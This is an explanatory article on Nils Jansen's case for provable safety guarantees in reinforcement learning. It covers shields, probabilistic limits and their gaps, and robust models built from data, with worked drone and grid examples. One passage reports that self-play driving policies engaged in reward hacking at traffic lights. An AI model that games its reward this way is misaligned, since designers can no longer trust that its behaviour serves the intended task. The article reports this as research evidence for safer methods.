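# Nils Jansen's case for provable guarantees and neurosymbolic methods in AI safety

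## What Jansen argues and why

Nils Jansen is a German computer scientist who works on the safety of artificial intelligence, especially machines that learn by trial and error. He argues that such machines should come with mathematical guarantees about what they will not do. To provide these guarantees, he combines machine learning with formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves systems correct. His doctoral thesis at RWTH Aachen University, *Counterexamples in Probabilistic Verification* (2015), was about finding bugs in systems that behave randomly. He moved to the University of Texas at Austin in 2016 and to Radboud University in Nijmegen in 2017, and has held the Chair of Artificial Intelligence and Formal Methods in Bochum since November 2023, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *ERC Starting Grant 2023*. He has also been Professor of Safe and Dependable AI at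 Radboud since September 2025, according to Radboud University's *Nils Jansen appointed Professor of Safe and Dependable Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The European Research Council funds much of this work through a grant for a project called Data-Driven Verification and Learning Under Uncertainty (DEUCE). The grant is worth 1.5 million euros, according to *ERC Starting Grant for Nils Jansen* (2022), a notice from VERSEN, the Dutch software engineering association. GSI's *Data-Driven Verification and Learning Under Uncertainty* (2023) lists the period as January 2023 to December 2027, but this database record predates Jansen's move to Bochum, so the dates may have changed.

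### A drone among buildings

Reinforcement learning (RL) means training an agent by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward. Jansen often explains it with the example of a delivery drone. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an article by Könighofer, Bloem, Jansen, Junges and Pranger in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the fullest version. The drone has to deliver a package without hitting a building. It gets a reward for reaching the target, a negative reward for a collision and a small negative reward for every step, which discourages delay. Over many flights it learns a policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. In current systems the policy is often a neural network, and nobody can tell from the network's numbers what the drone will do next to a wall in a crosswind.

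Proving anything about the drone requires a model of its surroundings. In the article, the city is represented as a grid. Each cell is a state, and the drone has four actions: north, east, south and west. Wind makes the outcome of an action uncertain. From one cell beside a building, "north" takes the drone to a free cell with probability *p* and into the building with probability 1 − *p*. The states, the actions and the probability of each next state after each action form a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action, not on how the drone got there.

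A specification is a precise, usually logical, statement of what the system must do or must never do. In this example, it says that the drone must not crash into a building. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of a system meets its specification, and model checking is formal verification by an algorithm that analyses all the behaviour the model allows. Suppose a policy sends the drone through three cells, and in each of them the wind has a 5 percent chance of pushing it into a wall. Simulating a hundred flights gives an estimate of the crash risk that varies from one batch of flights to the next. A model checker uses the MDP to compute the exact crash probability for that model, which is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. If the specification allows a risk of at most 5 percent, the policy fails and can be rejected before a real drone flies.

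### The argument in five premises

In *Safe Learning Systems*, his abstract for a lecture in Dortmund on 15 January 2026, Jansen points to the growing use of AI in healthcare, transportation and the military, and infers a "critical need" to understand how robust an AI's decisions are. He does not argue the point at length and hardly has to, since learning systems that steer vehicles or treatments can plainly do serious harm when they fail. He also asks why most autonomous systems have not yet taken up reinforcement learning (RL), and answers that "significant unsolved challenges" stand in the way. The harm he has in mind is therefore largely harm that RL would do if engineers deployed it as it is. On an earlier homepage, Jansen gave the overall goal of DEUCE as "to advance the real-world deployment of reinforcement learning". On this view, guarantees are a condition for using RL more widely.

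The second premise is that RL doesn't guarantee safety in training or in use, even with penalties. During training, an agent explores, learning what an action does by trying it. "It can harm itself and its environment, because it tries all possible actions," Jansen told the interviewer in Radboud University's *Using data to make the world safer*. After training, the agent follows the policy with the highest expected reward it has found. Expected reward is an average, so a rare crash may have little effect on it.

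Penalizing crashes may not be enough to prevent them. Suppose a short cut between two buildings earns a drone *g* more reward than the long way round but adds a probability *q* of a crash with penalty *c*. The policy with the highest expected reward takes the short cut whenever *qc* is smaller than *g*. A designer can raise *c*, but has to know *q* to know how far, and a drone facing a huge penalty may learn to stay where it is. Könighofer, Jansen and their co-authors saw an agent take a similar risk in one of the simulations in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The wind had a 5 percent chance in each cell of displacing the drone, and the agent restrained only by a penalty settled on the shortest and narrowest route, at a relatively high risk of hitting a building.

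Verification can provide the guarantees that RL lacks, but it requires a model and a formal specification. In *Intelligent and Dependable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a paper that accompanied an invited talk, Jansen (2023) describes many methods for verifying that a fixed model satisfies formal specifications, and calls it natural to apply them to AI. Mature software exists for MDPs. However, the guarantee applies only to what the model includes, so if the modeller left out a crane, for example, the proof doesn't cover collisions with cranes.

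CORDIS's *Verification mechanisms for reinforcement learning*, the European Union's public description of DEUCE, lists three obstacles that keep RL engineers from simply running a model checker.

- **Size.** A grid of 100 by 100 cells gives one drone 10,000 positions. Add a second aircraft and there are 100 million combinations; add a third and there are a trillion, before anybody has modelled speed or battery charge. Computer scientists call this growth the curse of dimensionality.
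- **Continuity.** The usual methods need a finite list of separate states, while a real drone's position, speed and heading vary smoothly.
- **Uncertain knowledge.** Nobody knows *p* exactly. In the interview with Radboud University, Jansen said that the wind data available to a delivery drone are not reliable enough, so his group computes in advance the worst that could happen and then settles for an acceptable amount of risk.

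Such caution has a drawback. Cubuktepe, Jansen, Junges, Marandi, Suilen and Topcu developed an example about steering a spacecraft past other objects in orbit, in which policies had to become more conservative as the uncertainty in the model grew.

The last premise is that learning from data can help verification overcome these obstacles, and it is the most speculative of the five. Jansen writes that his group sees the data-driven nature of a system that keeps learning "not as a threat to effective and rigorous verification", and wants to exploit the flexibility of machine learning. DEUCE's plan for the curse of dimensionality is to learn abstractions, which are smaller or simpler models that keep only what matters for the property to be proved. For a drone that must avoid walls, the model can leave out the outside temperature and the address on the package.

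Carr, Jansen, Topcu and others, for example, combined learning with proof for agents that see only part of the state and so need memory. They first train a recurrent neural network, which has memory, to act as the policy. They then extract from it a small controller with finitely many memory states, and a model checker computes how likely that controller is to meet the specification. If the result is too poor, they use a diagnosis of the problem to retrain the network or refine the controller, and check again. According to Jansen, the method handled models with up to millions of states, a thousand times more than comparable approaches.

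That is good evidence that learning can help with size. It doesn't address the problem of uncertain knowledge, because the checker still requires a model with known probabilities. The proof also covers only the extracted controller, not the network it came from. Jansen wrote in 2023 that the state of the art left all three obstacles "largely unaddressed".

### Is learned safety good enough?

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* sorts research on safe RL into three families. Reward shaping adjusts the reward so that safe actions earn more. Constrained RL adds a separate cost and trains the agent to keep it within a limit. Shielding, which Jansen and his co-authors favour, blocks unsafe actions as the agent runs, using a component that a computer derives from a model and a specification. A critic can accept that reward shaping and constrained RL don't prove an agent safe and still reply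 that, with enough training, they work well enough.

The critic has decent evidence. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports on simulated cars that learned by self-play, driving among copies of themselves. In one test, agents trained on ten maps caused collisions at a rate of about 43 percent, compared with 3.2 percent for agents trained on 10,000 maps. Constrained RL also has good results. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a standard method broke its safety constraint by a wide margin while training simulated robots, whereas the paper's own method, in its best setting, never broke it.

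Some of the critic's evidence comes from work on Jansen's own side of the debate. In a simulation with a second, hostile drone, the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded one. Jansen's group also works on methods that don't rely on proofs. On his earlier homepage, he announced Safe SLAC, a method by Yannick Hogewind and colleagues in the group. It learns from camera images with the help of a "safety critic", a learned component in place of the computed one that a shield would use.

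Jansen's side replies first by pointing to what happens during training. The unshielded drone learned to avoid collisions by having them, while the shielded drone never had one and learned in a fraction of the time. Jansen also reports that in experiments where the agent saw only part of its surroundings, even a fully trained agent without a shield occasionally acted unsafely.

Results from other groups support the same conclusion. The self-play cars' at-fault collision rate stopped improving at around 10,000 maps. With 50,000 maps it was 3.8 percent, no better within the margin of error. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained driving policies on the map of a real city where they hope to deploy them. They found reward hacking at traffic lights, where the policies collected reward in ways the designers had not intended, and no incentive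 to stop at stop signs. A shield would have enforced the stop signs, but only if the specification included them. *SPACeR* (2025) credits large-scale self-play with robust driving policies but warns that policies which maximise reward may behave unpredictably around people.

The spotless record in constrained RL also needs careful reading, because *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* counts a policy as safe when its estimated cumulative cost stays under a limit, and a policy can meet that limit on average while individual runs exceed it. Researchers in this field do not overstate the record. The impact statement of *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends "conservative safety mechanisms" and further validation before anyone uses the method on physical machines.

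How reliable a system must be depends on its job. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites human crash rates ranging from one per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco to one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres across the United States, and reports that the RL drivers of early 2025 fell far short of human reliability. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car matches the better figure, a tester would need about 2.4 million kilometres without a crash. A simulator can cover that distance quickly, but the result then holds for the simulator, which is also a model, so the critic still depends on models, as verification does. Model checking covers everything the model allows, while simulation only takes samples. Samples are probably enough for a warehouse robot that occasionally nudges a padded shelf, but they are a weaker basis for trusting cars, and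 Jansen's premise is persuasive there.

### What "neurosymbolic" means in his lectures

Jansen now describes this programme as neurosymbolic AI. The term generally covers any combination of neural networks with explicit, logic-based reasoning. In *A Roadmap Towards Practical Applications of Neurosymbolic Learning and Reasoning*, Thanapalasingam, ten Teije and van Harmelen hope to combine the adaptability of neural networks with the precision of logic. Recent usage is broader, and *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) applies the term to language models that call external tools and to designs in which a symbolic checker inspects a language model's output.

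Jansen means something narrower by "neurosymbolic". His abstract for the inaugural lecture in Bochum on 23 October 2024, reproduced in Ruhr University Bochum's *Inaugural lecture Nils Jansen* (2024), describes formal methods as "a rigorous and structured backbone for symbolic AI methods". The Dortmund abstract repeats the phrase, then narrows the subject to formal verification, especially model checking. Jansen also describes his programme without the neurosymbolic label. In *Dependable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, the abstract of a joint talk in Oxford, Jansen, Badings and Suilen take a "neuro-symbolic stance" that combines formal methods, machine learning and control theory. The abstract of Jansen's 2023 paper has almost the same sentence, with "broad" in place of "neuro-symbolic".

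The organisers of Jansen's lectures have sometimes put the case more strongly than he does. RC Trust's *AI Colloquium with Prof. Nils Jansen on safe learning systems* (2026) called verification "no longer optional" and promised methods to keep learning systems safe even when conditions change. In his abstract for the same lecture, Jansen offers to "explore" how uncertainty can enter a formal model, and presents uncertainty as a problem for model checking. In Bochum he spoke more bluntly about the danger than about the solution, saying that while a system is learning, it is "completely unclear whether the system could endanger itself or its environment".

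### Scope

Jansen's case concerns machines that make sequential decisions and act in the world. He describes his field as decision-making under uncertainty, a branch of AI, and his chair at Ruhr University Bochum takes its problems from autonomous systems, industrial projects and robot planning. His lecture abstracts, the DEUCE description and the 2023 paper mention neither large language models nor catastrophic risk from AI. The closest link to the debate over such risk is the shielding article's citation of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues for AI systems with provable safety. The article cites it for the statement that RL provides no safety guarantees.

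*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies model checking to the text that language models produce, using a logic for statements about probabilities. Jansen is not an author of the paper, but he has worked with Dennis Gross before.

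## What "provably safe" means: the example of shields

The main example of a neurosymbolic method in Jansen's survey writing is the shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions while an agent runs. The idea came from the design of reactive systems, programs that respond continuously to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied it to RL, and Jansen later helped extend it to environments that involve chance. Computing the shield doesn't involve the learned policy, so the proof doesn't depend on what is inside the neural network.

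A shield can act before or after the agent's choice. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, pre-shields are simple to add when the learning algorithm accepts a list of forbidden actions, as versions of several common algorithms do. Post-shields are generally easier to attach, but they can distort learning. An agent that chooses east but is sent north by the shield learns something false if it credits the reward to east. Crediting the reward to north, the action it actually carried out, avoids this problem.

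### Absolute guarantees

An absolute guarantee is a proof that the system never reaches a bad state, whatever the modelled environment does. To obtain one, the modeller removes the probabilities from the MDP and treats the environment as an opponent. In the article's drone grid, columns are numbered and rows are lettered, and the drone crashes if it enters 5A or 5B, where a building stands. The wind blows from the southwest. If the drone flies north from 3A, the opponent chooses whether it arrives in 3B or drifts into 4B. The proof has to cover both outcomes, however rare the gust that causes the drift.

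The algorithm works backwards from the crash. It first marks the unsafe states as dangerous. It then marks every state in which, whichever action the drone takes, the opponent can respond with a move to a dangerous state. It repeats this step until there are no more states to mark.

Cell 4A joins in the first round. In the article's diagram, the drone can move north or east from there, and the opponent can push it into 5B after either move. Suppose 4B has also joined. From 3A, both moves, north and east, can end in 4B, so 3A joins in the next round, although it doesn't touch the building.

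The states that never join make up what game theorists call the winning region. In each of them, the drone has one or more actions that are certain to keep it in the region, and the shield allows exactly those actions. A drone that starts in the region therefore never leaves it, which completes the proof. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a car heading for a cliff to show why the backward search matters. The shield has to slow the car long before the edge, when nothing abnormal has happened yet. If the starting state is dangerous, no absolute shield exists, and the designers have to relax the specification.

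Könighofer, Jansen and their co-authors tested an absolute pre-shield in the simulation with a hostile second drone. They modelled that drone as an opponent that tries to collide, so the guarantee holds however it flies. They trained agents for about 120,000 steps and averaged the results over five runs. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* charts the unshielded agent's accumulated violations on a scale that runs to 1,500, while the shielded agent had none. The shielded agent also learned much faster, because the shield handled the hard part of the task, avoiding the second drone, and the agent only had to learn the delivery.

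### Probabilistic guarantees

Absolute safety is often impossible to guarantee. A drone may be unable to rule out a collision with an aircraft that flies erratically, and its sensors will occasionally fail. Assuming that sensors never fail is too optimistic, while assuming that they always fail leaves the drone nothing useful to do. A probabilistic guarantee is a proof that the chance of reaching a bad state stays below a stated limit. The probabilistic shield in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* keeps the probabilities of the MDP and uses a limit ε on the risk over the next *h* steps.

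Let *x*(*s*, *h*) be the smallest possible chance of reaching an unsafe state from state *s* within *h* steps, which the drone achieves by acting as safely as it can. This chance is 1 in every unsafe state. In every other state it is 0 when no steps are left, and otherwise

*x*(*s*, *h*) = min over actions *a* of Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · *x*(*s′*, *h* − 1),

where the sum runs over all possible next states *s′*. The sum is the risk after action *a*, averaged over the places where the wind may carry the drone. The shield allows an action if its sum is at most ε.

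An example with invented numbers shows how this shield differs from the absolute shield. Suppose the wind displaces the drone 5 percent of the time, 3B carries no risk, and even the safest move from 4B carries a 5 percent risk. From 4A, the drone is certain to hit the building if it moves east and has a 9.75 percent risk (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05) if it moves north. From 3A, one cell back, the risk is about 9.5 percent if it moves east but only 0.25 percent (0.05 × 0.05) if it moves north. With ε at 0.05, the shield allows north from 3A and blocks east, whereas the absolute shield classifies 3A as dangerous whatever the drone does. In 4A, both moves exceed ε, so designers need a fallback for states like this, such as landing or taking the least risky action.

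The horizon *h* matters because small risks add up. A risk of 0.1 percent per step comes to about 63 percent over a thousand steps, so a limit on the total risk over unlimited time would forbid almost everything. Designers can set *h* to the length of the mission or the life of the battery.

If the horizon is too short, however, the shield misses traps that close slowly. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2020), Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues used a horizon of ten steps in Pac-Man, a game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. With one ghost in a small maze, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4 to 84 percent. With three ghosts in a larger maze, the share rose only from 1 to 7 percent, and with four it stayed at zero. Looking ten steps ahead did not stop the ghosts from encircling the player, although the shield still improved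 the scores.

The article's own test of the probabilistic shield used the windy simulation, with a 5 percent chance of displacement in each cell. The horizon was 20 steps, and the test compared an unshielded agent with agents behind shields with ε set to 0, 0.03 and 0.05.

- **Violations.** The lower the limit, the fewer crashes occurred in training.
- **Reward.** The agents with limits of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more than both the unshielded agent and the agent with a limit of 0.
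- **Route.** With a limit of 0, the drone flew all the way round the building, which was the longest path. With 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls than the unshielded drone.

Tolerating a little risk clearly helped here. The charts show the number of crashes during training, but not whether each agent's chance of crashing on a flight stayed below its ε.

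### How a limit of 10 percent allows a risk of 34 percent

For this shield, ε does not cap the agent's total risk. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows this with an example in which an agent takes four steps. At each step it can choose action A, which is always safe, or action B, which has a 0.1 chance of failing. The specification allows a total failure chance of at most 0.1 over the four steps, so a policy that meets it can choose B with certainty only once.

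At the first step, the shield calculates the risk of B assuming the agent will choose A from then on. The result is 0.1, so the shield allows B. If the agent survives, the shield gets the same result at the next step, because the recursion doesn't include the risk from earlier steps. An agent that chooses B at all four steps fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34, which is more than three times the limit. Over 20 steps, the same rule would allow a failure probability of about 0.88.

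Könighofer, Jansen and their co-authors still prefer this rule to stricter ones. One stricter rule tracks past risks and allows B only if the agent hasn't taken it before. They object that such rules tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they restrict an agent because of risks it has already survived. Another alternative is to forbid B altogether. That works in this example, but in general it can block every action even where safe policies exist. In 2020, Jansen and colleagues considered a similar rule, which assesses each action on the assumption that the agent will make the worst possible choices afterwards. They warned that it might leave the agent with no allowed action. They also conceded that, under the shield they chose instead, a run of bad choices could violate the specification with high probability.

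The point about survived risks is only partly convincing. It makes sense for a drone in mid-flight, which can't undo a risk it has already taken. But an aviation authority wants to know how many flights in a thousand end in a crash, including those that crash after the first risk. The shield proves that after every permitted action there is still a way to continue with a risk of at most ε over the horizon. This is useful but weaker than a probabilistic guarantee on the agent's behaviour. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall make the same criticism of the 2020 shield in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They say it gives no formal guarantee for the policy and may violate safety in practice. Jansen and his co-authors acknowledge the problem. Their article promises zero violations only for absolute shields, and its conclusion lists "meaningful probabilistic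 guarantees" among the open challenges.

### Why no shield can have both properties

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that a better rule cannot always close the gap. Sebastian Junges, who co-wrote the article with Jansen, also co-wrote this paper. A shield is safe if it keeps the chance of failure within the limit for every policy an agent might bring, and fully permissive if it never interferes with a policy that already respects the limit. A shield can have both properties when the limit is zero. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, however, there is an MDP with only five states for which no shield has both.

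The proof uses a limit of 0.5 and a fair coin that sends the agent to a left room or a right room. Each room has a harmless action and a fatal one. A policy that chooses the fatal action in only the left room or only the right room fails half the time, which the limit allows. A policy that chooses it in both rooms always fails.

Suppose the agent lands in the left room and picks the fatal action. If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with the safe policy that picks the fatal action only in the left room. If the shield allows it, the shield has to block the fatal action in the right room, because otherwise the policy that picks the fatal action in both rooms would get through. But that interferes with the safe policy that picks the fatal action only in the right room.

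More computing power would not help, because the shield has information only about the path the agent has taken, while the failure chance also depends on what the policy would have done in the other room.

### Shields that keep to the limit

Heck and colleagues propose several replacements, each of which gives up part of the ideal. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on the paths it did not take. It keeps a running total of the extra risk taken, weighted by the probability of the path so far, and intervenes when the total would pass the limit. This works in the four-step example, where the first B brings the total to 0.1 and a second would add 0.9 × 0.1, for a total of 0.19, so the shield blocks it. It fails in the coin example, because each fatal action adds only 0.5 on its own path and the shield allows both. The optimistic shield never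 interferes with a safe policy, but it can't guarantee that the risk stays within the limit.

The pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the paths not taken. It guarantees the limit, but in the experiments it allowed almost nothing that an absolute shield would have blocked.

Heck and colleagues use the term saturated shields for those between these extremes that are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any further policy. In the coin example, one saturated shield permits the fatal action only on the left, and another only on the right. The researchers prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no algorithm that computes one outright. Instead, they approach one step by step, starting from a shield that allows only the safest actions and going through a record of the agent's choices. They permit a recorded choice only if the worst policy the shield would then allow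 still respects the limit.

The offline version uses an existing log, and the online version builds its record while the agent runs. The online version can't update in the middle of a run. If it did, it could permit the fatal action in the left room during a run that went left and in the right room during a run that went right, so the policy as a whole would be fatal in both rooms.

The experiments covered a slippery corridor, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery grids. The table shows some of the results. The "greedy" agent ignores safety, and the "random" agent picks actions at random. In each cell under a shield, the first figure is the chance of failure and the second is the share of actions that the shield allowed. "Step-by-step" is a variant of the 2020 shield by Jansen and colleagues, which evaluates each step separately.

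| Task, agent and limit | No shield | Absolute | Step-by-step | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone grid, greedy, 20% | 24% | 0% / 21% | 24% / 100% | 16% / 54% | 20% / 66% |
| Large drone grid, greedy, 20% | 91% | 0% / 16% | 14% / 92% | 20% / 73% | 20% / 74% |
| Large drone grid, greedy, 5% | 91% | 0% / 16% | 0% / 16% | 5% / 25% | 5% / 26% |
| Power management, greedy, 5% | 48% | 0% / 77% | 48% / 100% | 5% / 84% | 5% / 85% |
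| Small drone grid, random, 20% | 96% | 0% / 72% | 5% / 84% | 0% / 72% | 0% / 72% |

On the small drone grid, the older step-by-step shield allowed every action of the greedy agent and exceeded the limit. The offline shield used exactly the permitted 20 percent and allowed three times as many actions as the absolute shield. On the large grid with a limit of 20 percent, however, the step-by-step shield happened to stay within the limit and allowed more actions than either new shield.

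The new shields did no better than the absolute one for the random agent, probably because they permit a risky choice only after a particular history, and random behaviour seldom repeats a history. A simpler version that ignores history allowed 81 percent of the random agent's actions and stayed within the limit.

The computing demands look manageable. On a single processor core, the online shield handled at least 700 decisions per second, compared with at least 2,200 for the absolute shield, and none of the shields built from records added more than 500 megabytes of memory. In most cases, the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 recorded steps. On the small drone grid, the online shield slowed from 2,200 decisions per second with ten-step runs to 300 with 200-step runs, which should still be fast enough for a delivery drone. All of these shields assume that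 the MDP is fully known.

Another way around the theorem is to give the shield more information. In the 2025 method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the agent starts with a risk budget equal to the limit. With each action, it must declare how much budget it would have left in each state it might reach next. The shield accepts the declaration only if the average of these amounts, weighted by the probability of each state, is no more than the current budget. No amount may be smaller than the lowest risk achievable from that state.

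In the coin example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. If its policy is fatal only on the left, the agent declares 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, and if its policy is fatal only on the right, it declares the reverse. A policy that is fatal in both rooms would need 1 for each, and the average of 1 exceeds the budget, so the shield rejects it.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) extended the method to models with uncertain probabilities and proved, under mild assumptions, that their shield admits every safe policy and no unsafe one. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agent declares in advance how much risk it means to take in the room it never enters. Learning is harder, though, since the agent has to learn to divide its budget as well as to fly, and a policy trained without budgets can't simply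 be placed behind such a shield.

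## Guarantees when the model is learned from data

A shield's reliability depends on the probabilities in its MDP, which for a real drone must be estimated from flight records. According to CORDIS, DEUCE aims for guarantees that remain valid when knowledge of the environment is imprecise, using methods called data-driven verification. The basic idea is to find the models of the environment that fit the data and prove the safety property for all of them.

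### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023), a position paper that Jansen co-wrote, distinguishes two reasons why an agent may not know what will happen. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment, which more data cannot remove. A car that accelerates several times with the same force won't reach exactly the same speed each time, because of small effects that nobody can measure precisely enough. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about the environment, which more data can reduce. The paper's example is a car whose engineers know only that its mass lies between 950 and 1,050 kg. The mass affects how the car accelerates, but it is fixed, and weighing the car more accurately would narrow the range.

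The probabilities in an MDP describe aleatoric uncertainty well but are a poor fit for the unknown mass, because without further information nothing justifies calling 1,000 kg more likely than 960 kg. An engineer who picks a probability distribution anyway adds an assumption to the proof. The two kinds of uncertainty can also occur together. Whether a gust displaces a drone on a given flight is a matter of chance, and someone who has watched only 50 flights is also unsure of the probability.

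The simplest way to fill in the probabilities in an MDP is to use point estimates, each being the share of past attempts that ended in a given state. Badings and colleagues object that such estimates carry statistical errors, especially when data are scarce. Suppose the wind displaces a drone 10 percent of the time. An engineer who watches 20 attempts has a 12 percent chance of seeing no displacement. The point estimate would then be zero, and a model checker would prove that the wind never moves the drone. Badings and colleagues also point out that the best policy is usually very sensitive to small changes in the probabilities, so a small error can lead to a much worse policy.

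Experiments support the first objection. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared shields on variants of three simulated tasks, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields built from point estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate, while shields that allowed for uncertainty in the estimates met it. The researchers measured safety on only 15 episodes at a time, so the measured levels are approximate.

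### The worst case over many models

An interval MDP gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number. It is one kind of robust MDP, a model in which the true probabilities may be anywhere in a given set. The aim is to find the policy with the best worst case:

max over policies π of min over models *M* in 𝓜 of *P*(π meets φ in *M*),

where 𝓜 is the set of all MDPs that fit the intervals and φ is the specification. As with an absolute shield, the calculation amounts to a game against an opponent, except that this opponent chooses probabilities within the intervals and chance then decides the outcome.

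Badings and colleagues illustrate the worst case with an action that leads to one state with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and to another with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. If the agent wants to reach the first state, the worst case is a probability of 0.6 rather than the lower bound of 0.5, because the two probabilities must add up to 1 and the second can be at most 0.4.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024), a survey Jansen co-wrote, describes a quick way to find this answer. Each outcome first gets its minimum probability, here 0.5 and 0.2, which leaves 0.3 to assign. The worst outcome then gets as much of this as its maximum allows, another 0.2, and the better one gets the remaining 0.1. A model checker repeats this step for every action in every state until the values settle. The widely used model checkers PRISM and Storm can both do this.

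A shield based on an interval MDP falls between the absolute and probabilistic shields. With no data, every interval runs from just above 0 to 1, so the opponent can make the worst possible outcome almost certain, and the shield is nearly as strict as an absolute one. As data accumulate, the intervals shrink towards single numbers, and the shield approaches the probabilistic one.

### How samples become a guarantee

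Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the width of the intervals. If the data contain *N* independent samples of an action in a given state, the true probability of an outcome lies within

η = √(ln(2/δ) / 2*N*)

of the estimate, except with a probability of at most δ. A proof about the whole model needs all the intervals to be correct at once. Suppose the model has 100 uncertain transitions and the engineers want 90 percent confidence overall. They can divide the permitted 10 percent error equally, so that δ is 0.001 for each transition.

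With 50 samples, η is then about 0.28. An action with an estimated failure chance of 0.05 could have a true chance as high as 0.33, so a shield with a limit of 0.1 blocks it. With 5,000 samples, η is about 0.03 and the worst case is about 0.08, so the shield allows the same action. The shield starts allowing it at about 1,520 samples.

Halving the margin takes four times as much data. The size of the model has only a small effect on the margin, because δ appears inside a logarithm. With a million transitions instead of 100, the margin at 5,000 samples would grow only from about 0.028 to 0.041. The main difficulty is that each action in each state needs its own samples.

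Hoeffding's inequality also requires more samples than necessary when events are rare. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are computed from the exact distribution of the number of failures. In the example above, such an interval would be tight enough to approve the action after fewer than 400 samples.

The 90 percent is the confidence level for the intervals, not the drone's chance of a safe flight. If engineers collected many datasets and built a set of intervals from each, all the true probabilities would lie inside their intervals for at least 90 percent of the datasets. For the other datasets, the proof could be wrong, and the engineers could not tell from the result.

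### Learning from a fixed dataset

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply this calculation to offline RL, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset without running its own experiments. Offline RL suits tasks where experiments are dangerous or expensive. An older policy, called the baseline, produced the data. Existing methods look for a policy that is very likely to perform at least about as well as the baseline, and they assume that the baseline is safe.

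Galesloot and colleagues drop that assumption. They build an interval MDP from the dataset and compute each action's worst-case chance of violating the specification, which is to reach a target without first entering an unsafe state. The shield removes every action whose chance exceeds the limit. It also removes these actions from the baseline and divides their probability equally among the remaining actions. The researchers add it to two existing methods, SPIBB and DUIPI. SPIBB departs from the baseline only where the dataset contains enough examples of an action. DUIPI penalizes actions whose value is uncertain.

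| Benchmark | States | Task | Failure limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet Chicken | 26 | Paddle close to a waterfall without going over | 20% |
| Random MDPs | 50 | Reach a goal while avoiding five traps | 20% |
| Frozen Lake | 64 | Cross slippery ice without falling into a hole | 20% |
| Pac-Man | about 118,000 | Cross a maze with two randomly moving ghosts | 1% |

They ran each experiment 1,000 times, collecting a new dataset each time, and calculated how much reward the resulting policy would earn in the true environment. They report the average over all runs and the average over the worst ten (1 percent).

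With small datasets, the shielded methods did better on both measures, and the gain was generally larger in the worst runs. In Pac-Man, the worst 1 percent of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every dataset size. With large datasets, the shielded and unshielded methods tended to perform similarly. On Frozen Lake with small datasets, the shielded methods learned cautious policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The unshielded policies also missed the goal, and they took unsafe actions.

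This is good evidence that a shield helps when data are scarce, but weaker evidence about how often the policies fail, because the researchers judged safety from the rewards. In these benchmarks, only unsafe states carry a negative reward, so a policy with a negative average must sometimes fail, as happened with the smallest datasets in Random MDPs. A policy with a positive average may still fail occasionally if its successes outweigh its failures. Part of the gain probably comes from the shield's extra information about which transitions are possible, rather than from the data.

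The guarantee is modest at these settings. With 90 percent confidence, after each action the shield allows, the agent can still continue in a way that has at most a 20 percent chance of failure, or 1 percent in Pac-Man. The rule doesn't account for risk already taken, so, like the 2020 shield, it doesn't cap the total risk of a run.

The theorem also assumes that every state has at least one action within the limit. If a state has none, the shield allows the action that comes closest and any others within a small margin of it, 0.02 in Frozen Lake and 0.01 in Pac-Man. The agent can then continue, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will stay within the limit.

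In some benchmarks, the shielded baseline even earned less reward as the dataset grew. Galesloot and colleagues had chosen limits that worked well for small datasets and kept them for all sizes. As more data narrowed the intervals, more actions fell under these limits, including some that the shield had correctly blocked before.

### Shields that learn during training

Offline learning needs data that someone has already collected, and in a new environment collecting it may be the dangerous part. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, including Jansen, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns the shield's model while the agent trains. It starts without any data, and every 1,000 episodes it updates the intervals from the agent's experience and computes a new shield.

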